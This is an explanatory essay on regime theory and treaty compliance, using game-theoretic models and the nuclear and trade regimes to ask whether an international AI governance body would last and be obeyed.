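# Would an international AI body last and be obeyed? Regime theory, its evidence, and the nuclear and trade comparisons

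## What regimes, compliance and durability mean

An international regime is the set of shared principles and rules by which states manage one part of their dealings with each other, such as trade, whaling or the spread of nuclear weapons. The study of regimes tries to explain why states make many agreements, and seem to keep most of them, when there is no government above them. No police force can arrest a state that breaks a treaty, and international courts can generally hear only the cases that states have agreed to bring before them. People who propose an international body on artificial intelligence (AI) assume that states would also make and keep agreements on AI, where agreements are few and new. Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on why states keep agreements and what counts as keeping one.

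Simmons (1998), in *Compliance with International Agreements*, a review of the research, explains why the pattern is surprising. Governments value the right to be the final judge of their own conduct, agreements can disadvantage them in the short term, and no central authority is likely to enforce them. Yet governments have given up part of that right. The International Court of Justice decided about one contested case a year during the Cold War and had a record 13 before it in 1995. The World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced a looser agreement, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), and the WTO's dispute procedures leave governments less discretion.

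### Regimes and organisations

*Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner, 1982) gives the standard definition of a regime as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures, written or unwritten, on which the expectations of states and other actors converge in one area of international relations. Principles are beliefs about how the world works and what is right, such as the belief in the trade regime that open markets make countries richer. Norms are general standards of behaviour, expressed as rights and obligations, such as the duty to offer every member of the trade regime the terms given to the most favoured one. Rules are specific requirements or prohibitions, such as a ceiling on a particular tariff. Procedures are the ways in which the group makes and carries out its collective choices, such as a round of trade negotiations.

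Krasner distinguishes a regime from a one-off bargain, which lapses when power or interests shift. During the Korean War the two sides observed certain limits, such as not bombing each other's sanctuaries. The political scientist Robert Jervis did not consider this a regime, because each side was following its short-run interest and changed its behaviour when that interest changed. A regime includes some sense of general obligation, so a state will accept a loss now, expecting others to do the same for it later.

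The four layers also matter for deciding whether a regime has survived. States can rewrite rules and procedures and still have the same regime, but once they abandon the principles and norms, the regime has ended or given way to another. A regime can also weaken without ending, as when practice drifts away from the rules. Krasner's example is the protection of diplomats. Governments that bug embassies weaken that regime, but they do it secretly, which suggests that they still accept the norm. When groups acting with the Iranian government's approval seized American diplomats, they challenged the norm itself. Trade preferences for poor countries are harder to classify. Rich countries treated them as a temporary exception within the existing regime, while speakers for the poor countries saw them as a new principle of redistribution.

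An international organisation, unlike a regime, is a body with members, a headquarters and staff. It may run all or part of a regime. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, whose inspectors check nuclear material, is an organisation, but the regime against the spread of nuclear weapons is much larger than the agency. The regime that protects diplomats has no organisation in charge of it. An organisation can also have a building and a budget without any rules on which anyone's expectations converge.

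### Two kinds of problem

How hard an agreement is to keep depends on the problem it addresses, and the two most important cases come from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, police hold two suspects in separate cells and invite each to confess. Each suspect gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve longer than if both had kept silent. Many economists and political scientists see tariffs the same way. Each government does better, at least with the industries that lobby it, by protecting its own producers, whatever the other government does, and both end up worse off than if they had both opened their markets. Even after signing a treaty, each side would still like to cheat while the other keeps the bargain.

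A coordination problem has no such temptation. Drivers need to agree on a side of the road, but once everybody drives on the right, nobody gains by switching to the left. Krasner, following Arthur Stein, notes that such a problem needs little more than the agreement itself. A prisoner's dilemma needs much more, because the parties have to be able to detect cheating and give each other a reason not to cheat.

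Regimes are no help in a third situation, where two states care only about being ahead of each other. Any gain for one is then a loss for the other, so they have nothing to bargain over. Krasner gives this as a reason regimes are rarer in security than in economic affairs. Much of the disagreement about an AI body is about which of these three situations the leading AI powers are in.

### Compliance, effectiveness, depth and durability

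Compliance is behaviour that matches what an agreement requires, whatever its cause. Effectiveness is the change in behaviour or outcomes that the agreement itself causes. *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala, 2000) showed that either can occur without the other. Depth connects the two. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) defined it as the extent to which an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

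Suppose that the fleets of several states land 80,000 tonnes of cod a year from a shared sea, and that the states sign a treaty with a total annual quota of 100,000 tonnes. The fleets stay within the quota, so compliance is perfect, but the treaty has not reduced fishing. Now suppose that the quota is 60,000 tonnes and the fleets land 65,000. They break the treaty, although it keeps 15,000 tonnes of fish in the sea every year. The table adds two cases in which the fleets would have changed size even without the treaty.

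| Case (thousand tonnes a year) | Quota | Catch without the treaty | Catch with the treaty | Compliance | Depth | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose quota | 100 | 80 | 80 | Full | 0 | 0 |
| Strict quota, partly ignored | 60 | 80 | 65 | Exceeded by 5 | 20 | 15 |
| Same loose quota, growing fleets | 100 | 120 | 100 | Full | 20 | 20 |
| Strict quota, shrinking fleets | 60 | 50 | 50 | Full | 0 | 0 |

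Nobody observes the figures in the column for the catch without the treaty. Downs and colleagues suggest two crude substitutes: the level of the activity when states signed, or a projection of the trend before that date. Either can mislead. In the last row, the level at signing was 80, and using it would give the treaty a depth of 20 that it does not have.

Most of these rows have real examples. Raustiala writes that for most of their history, the whaling treaties set total quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch, and compliance was close to perfect. Evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch data, so compliance was lower than it had seemed. Former Soviet states met many of their environmental commitments because their economies had collapsed. Los Angeles, by contrast, has failed for decades to meet American air-quality law, but its days above the ozone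 limit fell from around 180 a year in the late 1980s to an estimated 60 or fewer in 1999. Other causes may have contributed, though few people would argue that the law had no effect.

A good compliance record therefore does not by itself show that a treaty changed what states do. The lawyer Louis Henkin wrote that almost all nations observe almost all of their international obligations almost all of the time, and he meant it as evidence that international law matters. Raustiala points out that this would also be true if the law merely described what states were already doing. Downs and colleagues illustrate the problem with a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done harm. She counts the wrong notes at concerts in her own district, where rehearsals are down by 75 percent, and in a district that has made no cuts. She finds few mistakes in either and concludes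 that rehearsals are useless, without considering that her own orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States also choose their treaties, and they tend to join the ones they already meant to keep. The resulting bias, called the selection effect, complicates nearly every attempt to measure what treaties do.

It also underlies a long dispute about whether treaties need punishment to work. The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes developed the managerial view, which holds that most breaches come from unclear rules, lack of capacity or social and economic change, and that help and discussion are the best remedy. Downs and colleagues defend the enforcement view, which holds that states have managed without punishment because most of their treaties are shallow, and that deeper treaties will need it. Counting how often states comply cannot settle the dispute, because both views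 predict that states will keep shallow treaties.

Even counting compliance is difficult because, as Simmons observes, nobody knows what the denominator of a general compliance rate would be. It might be every occasion on which a state could have broken a rule and did not. Researchers can more easily count how often states obey the rulings of courts and panels, but those cases are a biased sample, since a government that submits to a ruling was probably prepared to give way.

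Durability is how long a regime or organisation stays in force and keeps working, which are different things. The cod treaty could remain in force for fifty years after its members stopped reporting their catches. Its commission could also keep meeting every spring under a quota that did nothing to protect the cod. A long life is therefore weak evidence that an agreement has any effect. It may even be a sign that the agreement is shallow, if it lasts because no member finds it burdensome enough to leave.

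### Three schools of thought

Scholars interpret this evidence differently depending on what they think drives states. Institutionalists, of whom Robert Keohane is the best known, hold that states build rules to deal with problems none of them can solve alone. Their strongest claim is that self-interest is enough to make the rules hold, because a state that breaks its word suffers for it in later dealings. Realists hold that power and interest decide what states do and that the rules follow from these. They can accept that compliance is common. Hans Morgenthau, a founder of the school, granted that states had mostly observed international law for four centuries, and attributed this to shared interests or the balance of power. The realists' strongest claim concerns the exceptions, since, in the words of Raymond Aron, whom Simmons quotes, "one does not judge international law by peaceful periods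 and secondary problems". A third group, which stresses norms and legitimacy, argues that officials nearly always feel bound by some principles and rules, and that these shape what a government takes its interests to be, so one cannot weigh the interests and the rules separately.

The boundaries between these schools are blurred, and some researchers add another approach that looks for causes inside states, in their parties, lobbies and courts. But the schools lead to different expectations of an AI body. A realist would expect members to obey it until it conflicted with a vital interest of a leading AI power. An institutionalist would ask how much the members will need each other's cooperation in future, and a scholar of norms would ask whether they regard its procedures as fair.

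### What an AI body might be asked to do

People have proposed several different jobs for an international AI body. It might assess the science, as an international panel of experts already does in a series of reports. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, and made no specific policy recommendations. A body might also set technical standards, verify that states or companies are observing agreed limits, or share access to the technology with countries that lack it. Setting standards is often close to a coordination problem, while limiting what a country may build looks much more like a prisoner's dilemma, so success at setting standards would be weak evidence that a body could make limits work.

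Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models can do a wide variety of tasks. Developers produce a model in a training run, a long computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. Those numbers are the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable hardware can run the model. Compute is the computing power, chiefly from specialised chips, used to train and run a model. Limits on compute appeal to people who want something to inspect, but Bengio and colleagues report that improvements come increasingly from techniques applied after the initial training. A limit on the initial training alone would miss those improvements.

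An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer publishes. The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* explains that publishing the weights gives start-ups and smaller governments access to advanced capabilities at much lower cost, and lets independent experts examine the models for risks. Publishing them also makes control harder. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), open-weight models catch up with closed ones in only a few months, so an agreement that covers only the developers of closed models might not contain a capability for long.

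### Kinds of evidence

Hardly any direct evidence exists on whether states would obey an AI body, so researchers draw on several sources. Formal reasoning can show which agreements would hold among self-interested states, given assumptions about what those states want. Statistical studies of treaties and organisations cover many cases, but the selection effect is a problem for most of them. Case histories, especially those of the nuclear and trade regimes, can trace why a particular government kept or broke a particular rule, though they rest on a handful of examples. Researchers can apply those lessons to AI by comparison, but only as far as the cases are alike. The record of the AI bodies that states have already set up bears on the question most directly, but it covers only a few years.

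## Reciprocity and when keeping an agreement pays

In a single prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other side does. But states usually deal with each other repeatedly, so a government that cheats this year has to expect its partners to react next year. Reciprocity means answering cooperation with cooperation, and a breach with a matching withdrawal of cooperation. Keohane (1986), in *Reciprocity in international relations*, argues that whatever makes states cooperate must be consistent with sovereignty and self-help. Reciprocity meets this condition because states carry it out themselves. Game theory can show when the threat of a matching response makes keeping an agreement the better choice.

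### The basic condition

Suppose two states have agreed to limit something, and in every round each decides whether to keep the agreement or cheat. If one cheats while the other keeps it, the cheater scores 5 points (T, for temptation) and the other scores 0 (S, for sucker). If both keep it, each scores 3 (R, for reward), and if both cheat, each scores 1 (P, for punishment). The numbers are arbitrary, but their order makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

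A discount factor, d, measures how much a state cares about later rounds. If d is 0.9, 3 points in the next round are worth 2.7 points today, and 3 points in the round after that are worth 2.43. This weight on later rounds is called the shadow of the future, and the shadow is long when d is close to 1.

The harshest form of reciprocity is permanent retaliation, in which a state keeps the agreement until its partner cheats and then cheats for ever. A state facing such a partner can compare two streams of points:

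- Keeping the agreement yields R in every round: R + dR + d²R + …, which adds up to R / (1 − d).
- Cheating yields T once and P in every later round: T + dP / (1 − d).

Keeping pays if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) gives R ≥ T(1 − d) + dP, and rearranging gives

d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

At 0.5, keeping the agreement and cheating are each worth 6 points. At 0.6, keeping is worth 7.5 points and cheating 6.5. At 0.4, keeping is worth 5 points and cheating about 5.7.

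The condition also shows why unequal agreements are fragile. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) makes this point with a similar model. If the two states divide their 6 points of joint reward as 4 and 2 instead of 3 and 3, the state with 2 points needs a d of at least 0.75 to keep the agreement, so it is the first to be tempted to cheat. A state that would suffer more from a breakdown will accept worse terms. If its score when both cheat were 0.5 instead of 1, it would keep the same agreement at a d of 0.67.

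### Slow detection and uncertain futures

So far the partner has responded after one round. If it needs k rounds to discover the cheating and react, the cheat collects T in each of them before the punishment starts. The same algebra then gives

dᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

Since d is below 1, raising it to a higher power makes it smaller, so the state has to care more about the future to keep the agreement.

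| Rounds before the partner responds | Lowest d at which keeping pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.92 |

Fearon's version runs in continuous time, so it is easier to think about in years. With the payoffs above, a state that discounts the future at 10 percent a year would keep the agreement as long as its partner could respond to cheating within about seven years. If successful cheating were worth 20 points instead of 5, that limit would drop to about thirteen months.

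Cold War arms control fits the emphasis on detection. As Fearon recounts, the United States and the Soviet Union argued for six years about a ban on all nuclear tests, but could not agree on how many inspections the Soviet Union would allow on its soil. In 1963 they settled for a limited ban that needed no inspectors. Either side could easily tell whether the other had resumed testing in the atmosphere, and could then resume its own. Reconnaissance satellites later made it possible to bargain over missiles and missile defences, which led to the agreements of 1972.

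The relationship may also end before a punishment takes effect. If it has a 10 percent chance of ending after each round, a state multiplies its discount factor by 0.9. A patient state with a d of 0.95 would then behave as if d were 0.855, which is just high enough to sustain cooperation when punishment takes four rounds to arrive. A 15 percent chance would lower the figure to 0.81, and a four-round lag would be too long. Discount factors can also differ between governments. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, expects leaders in their final term to care less about the future than leaders running for re-election.

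The argument would fail if both sides knew which round was the last. Nobody could punish cheating in that round, so both sides would cheat in it. Because they would do so whatever happened earlier, the threat of retaliation would not deter cheating in the round before, and so on back to the first. Oye considers this a minor problem in international relations, because governments do not generally know when their last dealing will occur. He worries more about actions that change the conditions of later dealings. Two rivals that set their military budgets every year face roughly the same choice each time, but a successful surprise attack could leave its victim unable to retaliate. A state considering such an attack can therefore face a decision that resembles a single round, even if it expects to deal with its rival for decades.

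States can sometimes reduce the temptation to cheat by dividing one large exchange into several smaller ones. Oye's example is a sale of a billion barrels of oil for thirty billion dollars. Either party might be tempted to keep both the oil and the money, but much less so if they trade through a series of deliveries and payments.

### Tit-for-tat and misread moves

Permanent retaliation keeps the mathematics simple, but few governments would abandon a useful agreement for ever over one breach. Tit-for-tat is a milder strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the other side's previous move. *The evolution of cooperation* (Axelrod, 2006; first published in 1984) reports computer tournaments in which strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma played against each other. Tit-for-tat proved the most robust. Axelrod attributes its success to never cheating first, retaliating when provoked,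 forgiving, and being easy for other players to understand.

Tit-for-tat cannot outscore its opponent in any single match, since it never cheats more often than the opponent does. It did well in the tournaments by getting many different opponents to cooperate for long runs. Small clusters of tit-for-tat players can also establish themselves among players who mostly cheat.

But because the punishment is lighter, it deters only more patient states. Suppose a state cheats once, accepts one round of retaliation and then returns to the agreement. It gains T − R, or 2 points, by cheating and loses R − S, or 3 points, in the next round, so cheating fails to pay only if 3d is at least 2. With these payoffs, tit-for-tat needs a d of at least 0.67, while permanent retaliation needs at least 0.5.

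Mistakes are a bigger problem. If two states both play tit-for-tat and one wrongly concludes that the other has cheated, it retaliates in the next round, the other retaliates in the round after, and they keep taking turns punishing each other. Each then averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. A second mistake can restore cooperation or leave both sides cheating in every round. If mistakes continue at random, even rarely, the two states will eventually spend a quarter of their rounds in each of the four combinations of moves, and average 2.25 points.

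A state can break the cycle by ignoring some apparent breaches, but too much leniency encourages cheating. If it ignores a share f of them, a partner's expected loss from a single breach falls from 3 points to 3(1 − f). A very patient partner gains from the breach once that loss is below 2 points, so the state can ignore at most one apparent breach in three.

Governments can misread each other in more ways than the players in a tournament can. Oye notes that Washington and Moscow had different ideas of what would violate their détente, the easing of tensions in the 1970s, and that the United States and the European Community disagreed about whether some domestic policies were disguised export subsidies. Even a government that reads its partner correctly may be unable to respond in kind. Arms manufacturers oppose cancelling a weapon when a rival country has cancelled its own, and industries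 that compete with imports oppose lowering tariffs when another country has lowered its own.

### Many states and the problem of who punishes

Oye groups the conditions for cooperation into the payoffs, the shadow of the future and the number of players. The first two come directly from the formulas above. In the concluding essay of the collection Oye introduced, Robert Axelrod and Keohane tested all three against historical cases. They argued that international regimes can reinforce reciprocity and institutionalize it.

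Cooperation is harder in a larger group, partly because the group is more likely to include a state that cares little about the future or cannot tell a breach from compliance. Punishment is the harder problem, because retaliation that would hurt only the cheat in a two-player game can hurt everyone in a larger one. If any one of twenty prisoners can convict the rest by confessing, a prisoner who confesses in retaliation for another's confession hurts all the others. Conditional cooperation may then spread the cheating it is supposed to deter. Oye sees something similar in the alliances of 1914, where retaliating against one member meant retaliating against all of them.

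Even when states can aim a punishment at the cheat, the state that carries it out loses something too. Suppose ten states have an agreement, and one of them could punish a violator by giving up 2 points. The punishment would deter later violations, which is worth 1 point to each of the ten. The group would gain 10 points and lose 2, but the state that acts would end up 1 point worse off than if it had done nothing, so each waits for another to do it. Economists call this kind of deterrence a public good, because everyone benefits from it whether or not they contributed.

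Reciprocity works better for some agreements than for others. Retaliation in trade is fairly easy to target, because a country can close its market to one partner and leave it open to the rest. An embargo on sensitive technology is harder to sustain, since a single supplier that ignores it can give the target what it needs. During the Cold War, Japan and the members of NATO kept a common list of goods that they would not sell to the Soviet Union. According to Oye, the list helped by defining what counted as a breach, so that allies did not retaliate over sales that it permitted. States can also reduce the number of parties by making regional or bilateral deals, but the gains are usually smaller, and the states left out may try to undermine these deals.

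Keohane distinguishes two kinds of reciprocity that help explain how larger groups cooperate. In specific reciprocity, particular partners exchange things they regard as equal in value, such as one tariff cut for another. Tit-for-tat is of this kind. In diffuse reciprocity, a state behaves well towards the group out of a general sense of obligation, and expects to benefit over time from others doing the same. States do not have to match each favour to a return, and one misread move is less likely to set off repeated retaliation. But it also makes it easier for a state to take without giving, so it depends on a degree of trust that rivals may not have.

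### Do states care more about being ahead?

The models assume that a state wants as many points as possible for itself. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, objected that this misunderstands realism. He argued that a state's security depends on its power relative to others, so states worry about what their partners gain. A state that expects its partners to gain more "will decline to join, will leave, or will sharply limit its commitment", even if it would benefit greatly itself (Grieco, quoted in Lieshout).

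The payoffs used earlier show how much damage this does. If a state subtracts half of its partner's score from its own, cheating alone is still worth 5, since the partner gets nothing, but mutual cooperation falls from 3 to 1.5 and mutual cheating from 1 to 0.5. The lowest d at which keeping the agreement pays rises from 0.5 to 0.78. If the state subtracts the partner's whole score, mutual cooperation and mutual cheating are both worth zero, and no amount of patience makes keeping the agreement pay.

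The objection weakens as the number of rivals grows. If a state compares itself with the average of ten equally important rivals, a gain for any one of them counts only a tenth as much. If an agreement with one rival doesn't affect the other nine, the threshold falls back to 0.56. A state that refuses every deal may also see its rivals gain from deals with each other. Concern about relative gains is therefore most likely to prevent agreement where two powers dominate and each mainly fears the other.

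Fearon, who cites formal work by Robert Powell among others, argues that the main difficulty is commitment. A state should mind its partner's larger gain only if the partner could later use it for military threats or economic extortion, and cannot credibly promise not to. Tit-for-tat may fail here, because by the time the stronger partner breaks its word, the weaker one may have lost the means to retaliate. But the two could in principle divide the gains in a way that preserved the balance of power between them. Fearon, like Duncan Snidal before him, complains that advocates of the relative-gains argument have not explained what prevents this. He also considers their evidence thin. Grieco's main case was a negotiation between the United States and the European Community over trade barriers, in which military considerations do not seem to have played a part. A government can also bargain hard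 for a bigger share without fearing what its partner will do with the rest.

### Bargaining before enforcement

Fearon's own objection is that the repeated prisoner's dilemma leaves out bargaining. It models whether states will keep a given agreement, but they first have to choose among many possible agreements, and they rarely prefer the same one. A long shadow of the future makes an agreement easier to keep but can make it harder to reach, because states have more reason to hold out for better terms when those terms will last for decades.

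In his model, two states choose between two possible deals, each of which is better for both than no deal, and each state prefers a different one. They hold out until one gives way, and both bear the cost of having no agreement in the meantime. Once they settle, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the terms they chose. If neither side gives way at once, the expected delay is

(x − y) / r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)],

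where x − y is the difference between the better and the worse deal, r is the yearly discount rate, and c₁ and c₂ are what each state loses per year without an agreement. In Fearon's example, the difference is 1, each state loses 5 a year and r is 10 percent, which gives an average delay of one year. If the states cared more about the future and r were 5 percent, it would be two years. If they lost only 1 a year each, with r back at 10 percent, it would be five.

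GATT negotiating rounds followed much the same pattern. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, governments made the decisive concessions only when the American president's negotiating authority was about to expire in 1967. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Fearon argues that governments fought over the terms because they expected to be bound by them.

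The result depends on some strong assumptions. Real negotiators can usually propose compromises, and Fearon concedes that bargaining theory doesn't clearly show whether a longer future still causes delay when they can. Some models with many possible offers predict almost immediate agreement. In talks among many states, a state that holds out has another reason to settle, because the others may go ahead without it. When negotiations with Britain over the Single European Act stalled in the 1980s, France and Germany could credibly threaten to form their own free-trade area. Such a threat puts less pressure on a state whose participation is essential.

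The model also points to a selection problem in the evidence for the managerial view. Governments that expect an agreement to be unenforceable have little reason to negotiate seriously, so those cases never enter the sample. This may help explain why researchers who study negotiations often find that governments argue about terms and hardly mention cheating. Fearon also uses part of this argument against Downs and colleagues. If fear of cheating were the only thing preventing much deeper cooperation, leaders should be unhappy about it and actively looking for better ways to monitor each other.

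### Applying the models to real cases

A high enough discount factor d makes cooperation possible but not certain. If each state expects the other to cheat in every round, neither gains by being the only one to keep the agreement, so permanent cheating is also stable, however patient they are. The formulas give only the conditions for cooperation, and finding out how often states meet them requires evidence of payoffs and discount factors from the historical record.

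The nuclear arms race of the 1950s can be read in three ways. The first is as a prisoner's dilemma that the superpowers failed to escape because they could not monitor each other. Matthew Evangelista, who studied the negotiations, concluded instead that most American officials preferred the race to any agreement they could conceivably reach. Game theorists call this Deadlock, and Oye advises analysts to consider it before asking why two states missed a common interest. Fearon offers a third reading. He quotes a memo of June 1955 in which the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy could not sustain the effort indefinitely and that the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return. To Fearon, this is the reasoning of a government that sees the race as costly and expects the other side to give way first. Better inspections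 would have mattered a great deal if the first reading is right, but very little under the other two.

Discount factors are also hard to observe. A government's patience may depend on its stability, the next election or pressure from domestic lobbies, and can vary by issue. In her study of monetary cooperation between the world wars, Simmons used government instability as a stand-in for impatience, and expected it to explain only a small part of why some governments cooperated and others did not.

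## Transaction costs and the design of treaties

Two states can care enough about the future to keep an agreement and still never make one, because they first have to find a bargain that suits both, write it down and decide how each will check on the other. Economists call the effort and expense of doing this, and of enforcing the result, transaction costs. Keohane (1982), in *The Demand for International Regimes*, argued that governments create regimes largely to reduce these costs. Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, used the same argument to explain why a regime can outlast the conditions that produced it.

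### Coase's theorem in reverse

The theory starts from a result by the economist Ronald Coase, which *After Hegemony* illustrates with a paint factory whose soot lands on a neighbouring laundry's washing. The factory could stop the soot for $10,000. The laundry could avoid it by drying indoors for $20,000, and the soot does more than $20,000 of damage. If the law makes polluters pay, the factory spends the $10,000. If the factory has a right to pollute, the laundry can pay it between $10,000 and $20,000 to stop. Either way, the soot stops at the lowest cost, and the law affects only who pays.

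Coase's result depends on costless bargaining, full information and clear legal liability. If negotiating cost more than the $10,000 the two businesses could save, they would not negotiate. If the laundry suspected the factory of exaggerating its costs, it might refuse a price that would have benefited both. And if no court enforced the deal, the factory could take the money and go on polluting.

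Keohane points out that world politics never meets any of these conditions. He infers from the theorem that if they held, governments could make each deal separately and would have no use for regimes. A regime is therefore useful to the extent that it makes up for the missing conditions. It can do little about legal liability, because governments guard their autonomy, so he expects most of its value to come from better information and easier bargaining.

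Bargaining can also be too easy. Suppose states A, B and C divide 100 points by majority vote. A and B agree to take 50 each, C offers A 60 and keeps 40, and B then offers C more than 40. Without transaction costs, this can go on forever. Keohane accepts this criticism of Coase, and it is a reason for a regime to make some bargains harder as well as others easier.

### What a regime does for its members

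Governments that lack **information** about each other's intentions can miss agreements that would benefit both sides, as buyers and sellers of used cars do. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one offer a low price, so owners of good cars refuse to sell. A secretariat can help by giving all members the same figures, and officials who meet regularly learn what their counterparts are likely to do. Keohane concludes that secrecy can be a handicap. American officials complain that their government leaks, but foreign partners can at least see how much support an agreement has in Washington, whereas they have to discount the promises of a more secretive government.

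**Monitoring** helps because an agreement can itself encourage bad behaviour, a problem economists call moral hazard. For example, a large bank that expects its central bank to rescue it has a reason to make risky loans. Monitoring does not solve every such problem. Weak states are often the keenest to join a research-sharing scheme, since they have much to gain and little to give, and the scheme fails if the strong states stay out.

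**Linked issues** let a government give way on one matter in return for something on another. Linking also gives a breach more serious consequences. Under GATT, a discriminatory trade deal violated a general rule as well as causing a dispute between two countries, so it justified retaliation. But linking issues from different regimes can become harder, because different ministries handle them and the ministry that would lose from the exchange will resist it.

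Reputation matters because a government with a poor record finds it harder to get partners, and a regime's rules give others a standard for judging that record. Keohane uses reputation and linkage to explain why governments sometimes obey a rule against their "myopic self-interest", meaning their interest in that issue alone. His evidence includes the "voluntary" export limits that the United States negotiated with its suppliers in the 1970s. Import quotas would have been simpler and more profitable, but they would have clashed with GATT. The negotiated limits often had loopholes that let imports keep rising, so GATT seems to have reduced protection as well as changed its form, though it plainly did not prevent it.

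Finally, a regime makes **later agreements easier to negotiate**, because its members do not have to settle procedures and principles again each time. Keohane expects a regime only where the transaction costs of separate agreements would exceed those of the same agreements inside a regime plus the cost of setting it up. This condition is more likely to hold when a field contains many connected issues, which he calls high issue density.

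### Why a regime might outlast its founder

Some invented numbers show what this implies for durability. Suppose a separate agreement takes 5 units of effort to negotiate, and an agreement inside a regime takes 2. Founding the regime costs 30 units and running it costs 6 a year. If governments make n agreements a year, the regime saves them 3n − 6 units annually. If they look ten years ahead and weigh every year equally, founding it pays when

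10(3n − 6) > 30,

which means more than three agreements a year. Once the regime exists, nobody can recover the 30 units, so keeping it pays whenever 3n is greater than 6, or at more than two agreements a year. Governments that make five agreements every two years would therefore keep a regime that they would not have founded.

The rival theory, hegemonic stability theory, holds that strong regimes need a hegemon, a single dominant state willing to bear much of the cost. In the same example, at five agreements a year, the regime saves 90 units over ten years. A state that receives half of this gains 45, so it would bear the founding cost of 30 alone. If no state receives more than a fifth, the largest gain is 18, which is less than the founding cost, and each state waits for another to act. The economist Charles Kindleberger argued that the world economy needs one such stabilising power,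 which implies that regimes should decay as power spreads.

Keohane objected that regimes change later than the balance of power does, that some institutions in a field last longer than others, and that regimes were much more extensive in the late twentieth century than under British leadership in the nineteenth. Hegemony may help to create a regime without being necessary to maintain it. In the example, a state that receives a fifth of the savings, or 3 units a year, still gains 1.8 units after paying a fifth of the running costs. But it would not pay the full 6 units alone, because that is more than it saves. The members must therefore keep sharing the cost, which is easier when they can deny the benefits to those that do not pay.

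Keohane found further support in Oliver Williamson's work on industries with a few large firms. In Williamson's model, communication and cooperation encourage each other. An industry can settle at a high or a low level of both, and it tends to stay there unless conditions change substantially.

The main historical evidence in *After Hegemony* is that American dominance declined in the 1970s without an immediate collapse of economic cooperation. The volume of industrial countries' exports fell only in the recessions of 1975 and 1982–83, and otherwise grew faster than their output. This does not show that the regimes were responsible, since trade can grow for other reasons, and Keohane says that both the trade and monetary regimes weakened during the decade. He also expects a long delay between the hegemon's decline and the disruption of its regimes but does not say how long, so almost any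 date of collapse would fit his prediction. A fairer test would compare regimes that lost the same leader, to see whether those that gave their members more information lasted longer.

Keohane also expected that as American power declined, states would turn to regimes in which members insure each other against events they might no longer be able to control. After the oil shock of 1973, for example, members of the International Energy Agency agreed to share supplies in an emergency. Such schemes need less power behind them, but they make little sense against a disaster that would hit every member equally hard.

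### Matching the design to the problem

Keohane's theory explains why states want regimes, but offers less explanation of why regimes take such different forms. In *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) assume that states deliberately choose a regime's form to suit the problem. They consider five features: membership, scope (the range of issues), centralisation (how far one body carries out the main tasks), control (mainly voting rules and vetoes) and flexibility. The table gives their conjectures, with a dash where they make none.

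| Problem facing the states | Membership | Scope | Centralisation | Control | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong temptation to cheat | Narrower | Wider | More | – | – |
| Conflict over how to share the gains | Wider | Wider | – | – | More |
| Many states | – | Wider | More | Less for each state | Less |
| Unequal contributions | – | – | – | More for large contributors | – |
| Uncertainty about what others are doing | – | – | More | – | – |
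| Uncertainty about what others want | Narrower | – | – | – | – |
| Uncertainty about consequences | – | – | More | More power to block | More |

Strict entry conditions help when states doubt each other's motives. The WTO requires applicants to bring important domestic rules into line before they join, and a government that plans to cheat soon afterwards is unlikely to do so. Without such conditions, membership would give other states no evidence of a government's intentions. A wider scope also helps against cheating because it gives the injured party more ways to retaliate. The US government may resist its winemakers' demands for a tariff on European wine because Europe could respond with a tariff on American beef.

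A treaty can centralise reporting or the authorisation of punishment without creating an international police force. The International Coffee Organization collected importing countries' reports of what exporters had shipped. The WTO authorises retaliation but leaves injured states to carry it out. Authorisation also reduces the danger that two states playing tit-for-tat will misread each other, because everyone can tell that the retaliation is a punishment and not a new violation.

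Some of the recommendations conflict. A strong temptation to cheat calls for a small membership, while a dispute over how to divide the gains calls for a larger one that allows more trade-offs. Koremenos and colleagues suggest that states with both problems might keep the membership small and widen the scope instead. But each added issue lengthens the negotiations, gives another party a chance to hold up the agreement, and increases the risk that a failure in one area will spread to the rest.

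The conjectures are generalisations rather than formal results, and each covers one problem while holding the others constant. They also assume that states value the future enough to cooperate. They may therefore help to design an institution where cooperation is possible, but they cannot show whether it is possible. The reasoning can also become circular, because if a researcher infers the problem from the treaty, every treaty will look like a sensible response. To test the conjectures properly, researchers have to measure the temptation to cheat and the uncertainty before they look at the treaty's design.

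### Why looser treaties may last longer

Governments sign treaties without knowing what pressures they will face later, and a rigid rule can force them to choose between an intolerable burden and an open breach. Escape clauses, fixed terms and exit clauses give them other options, so a treaty that includes these is not necessarily weaker than one that allows no exceptions.

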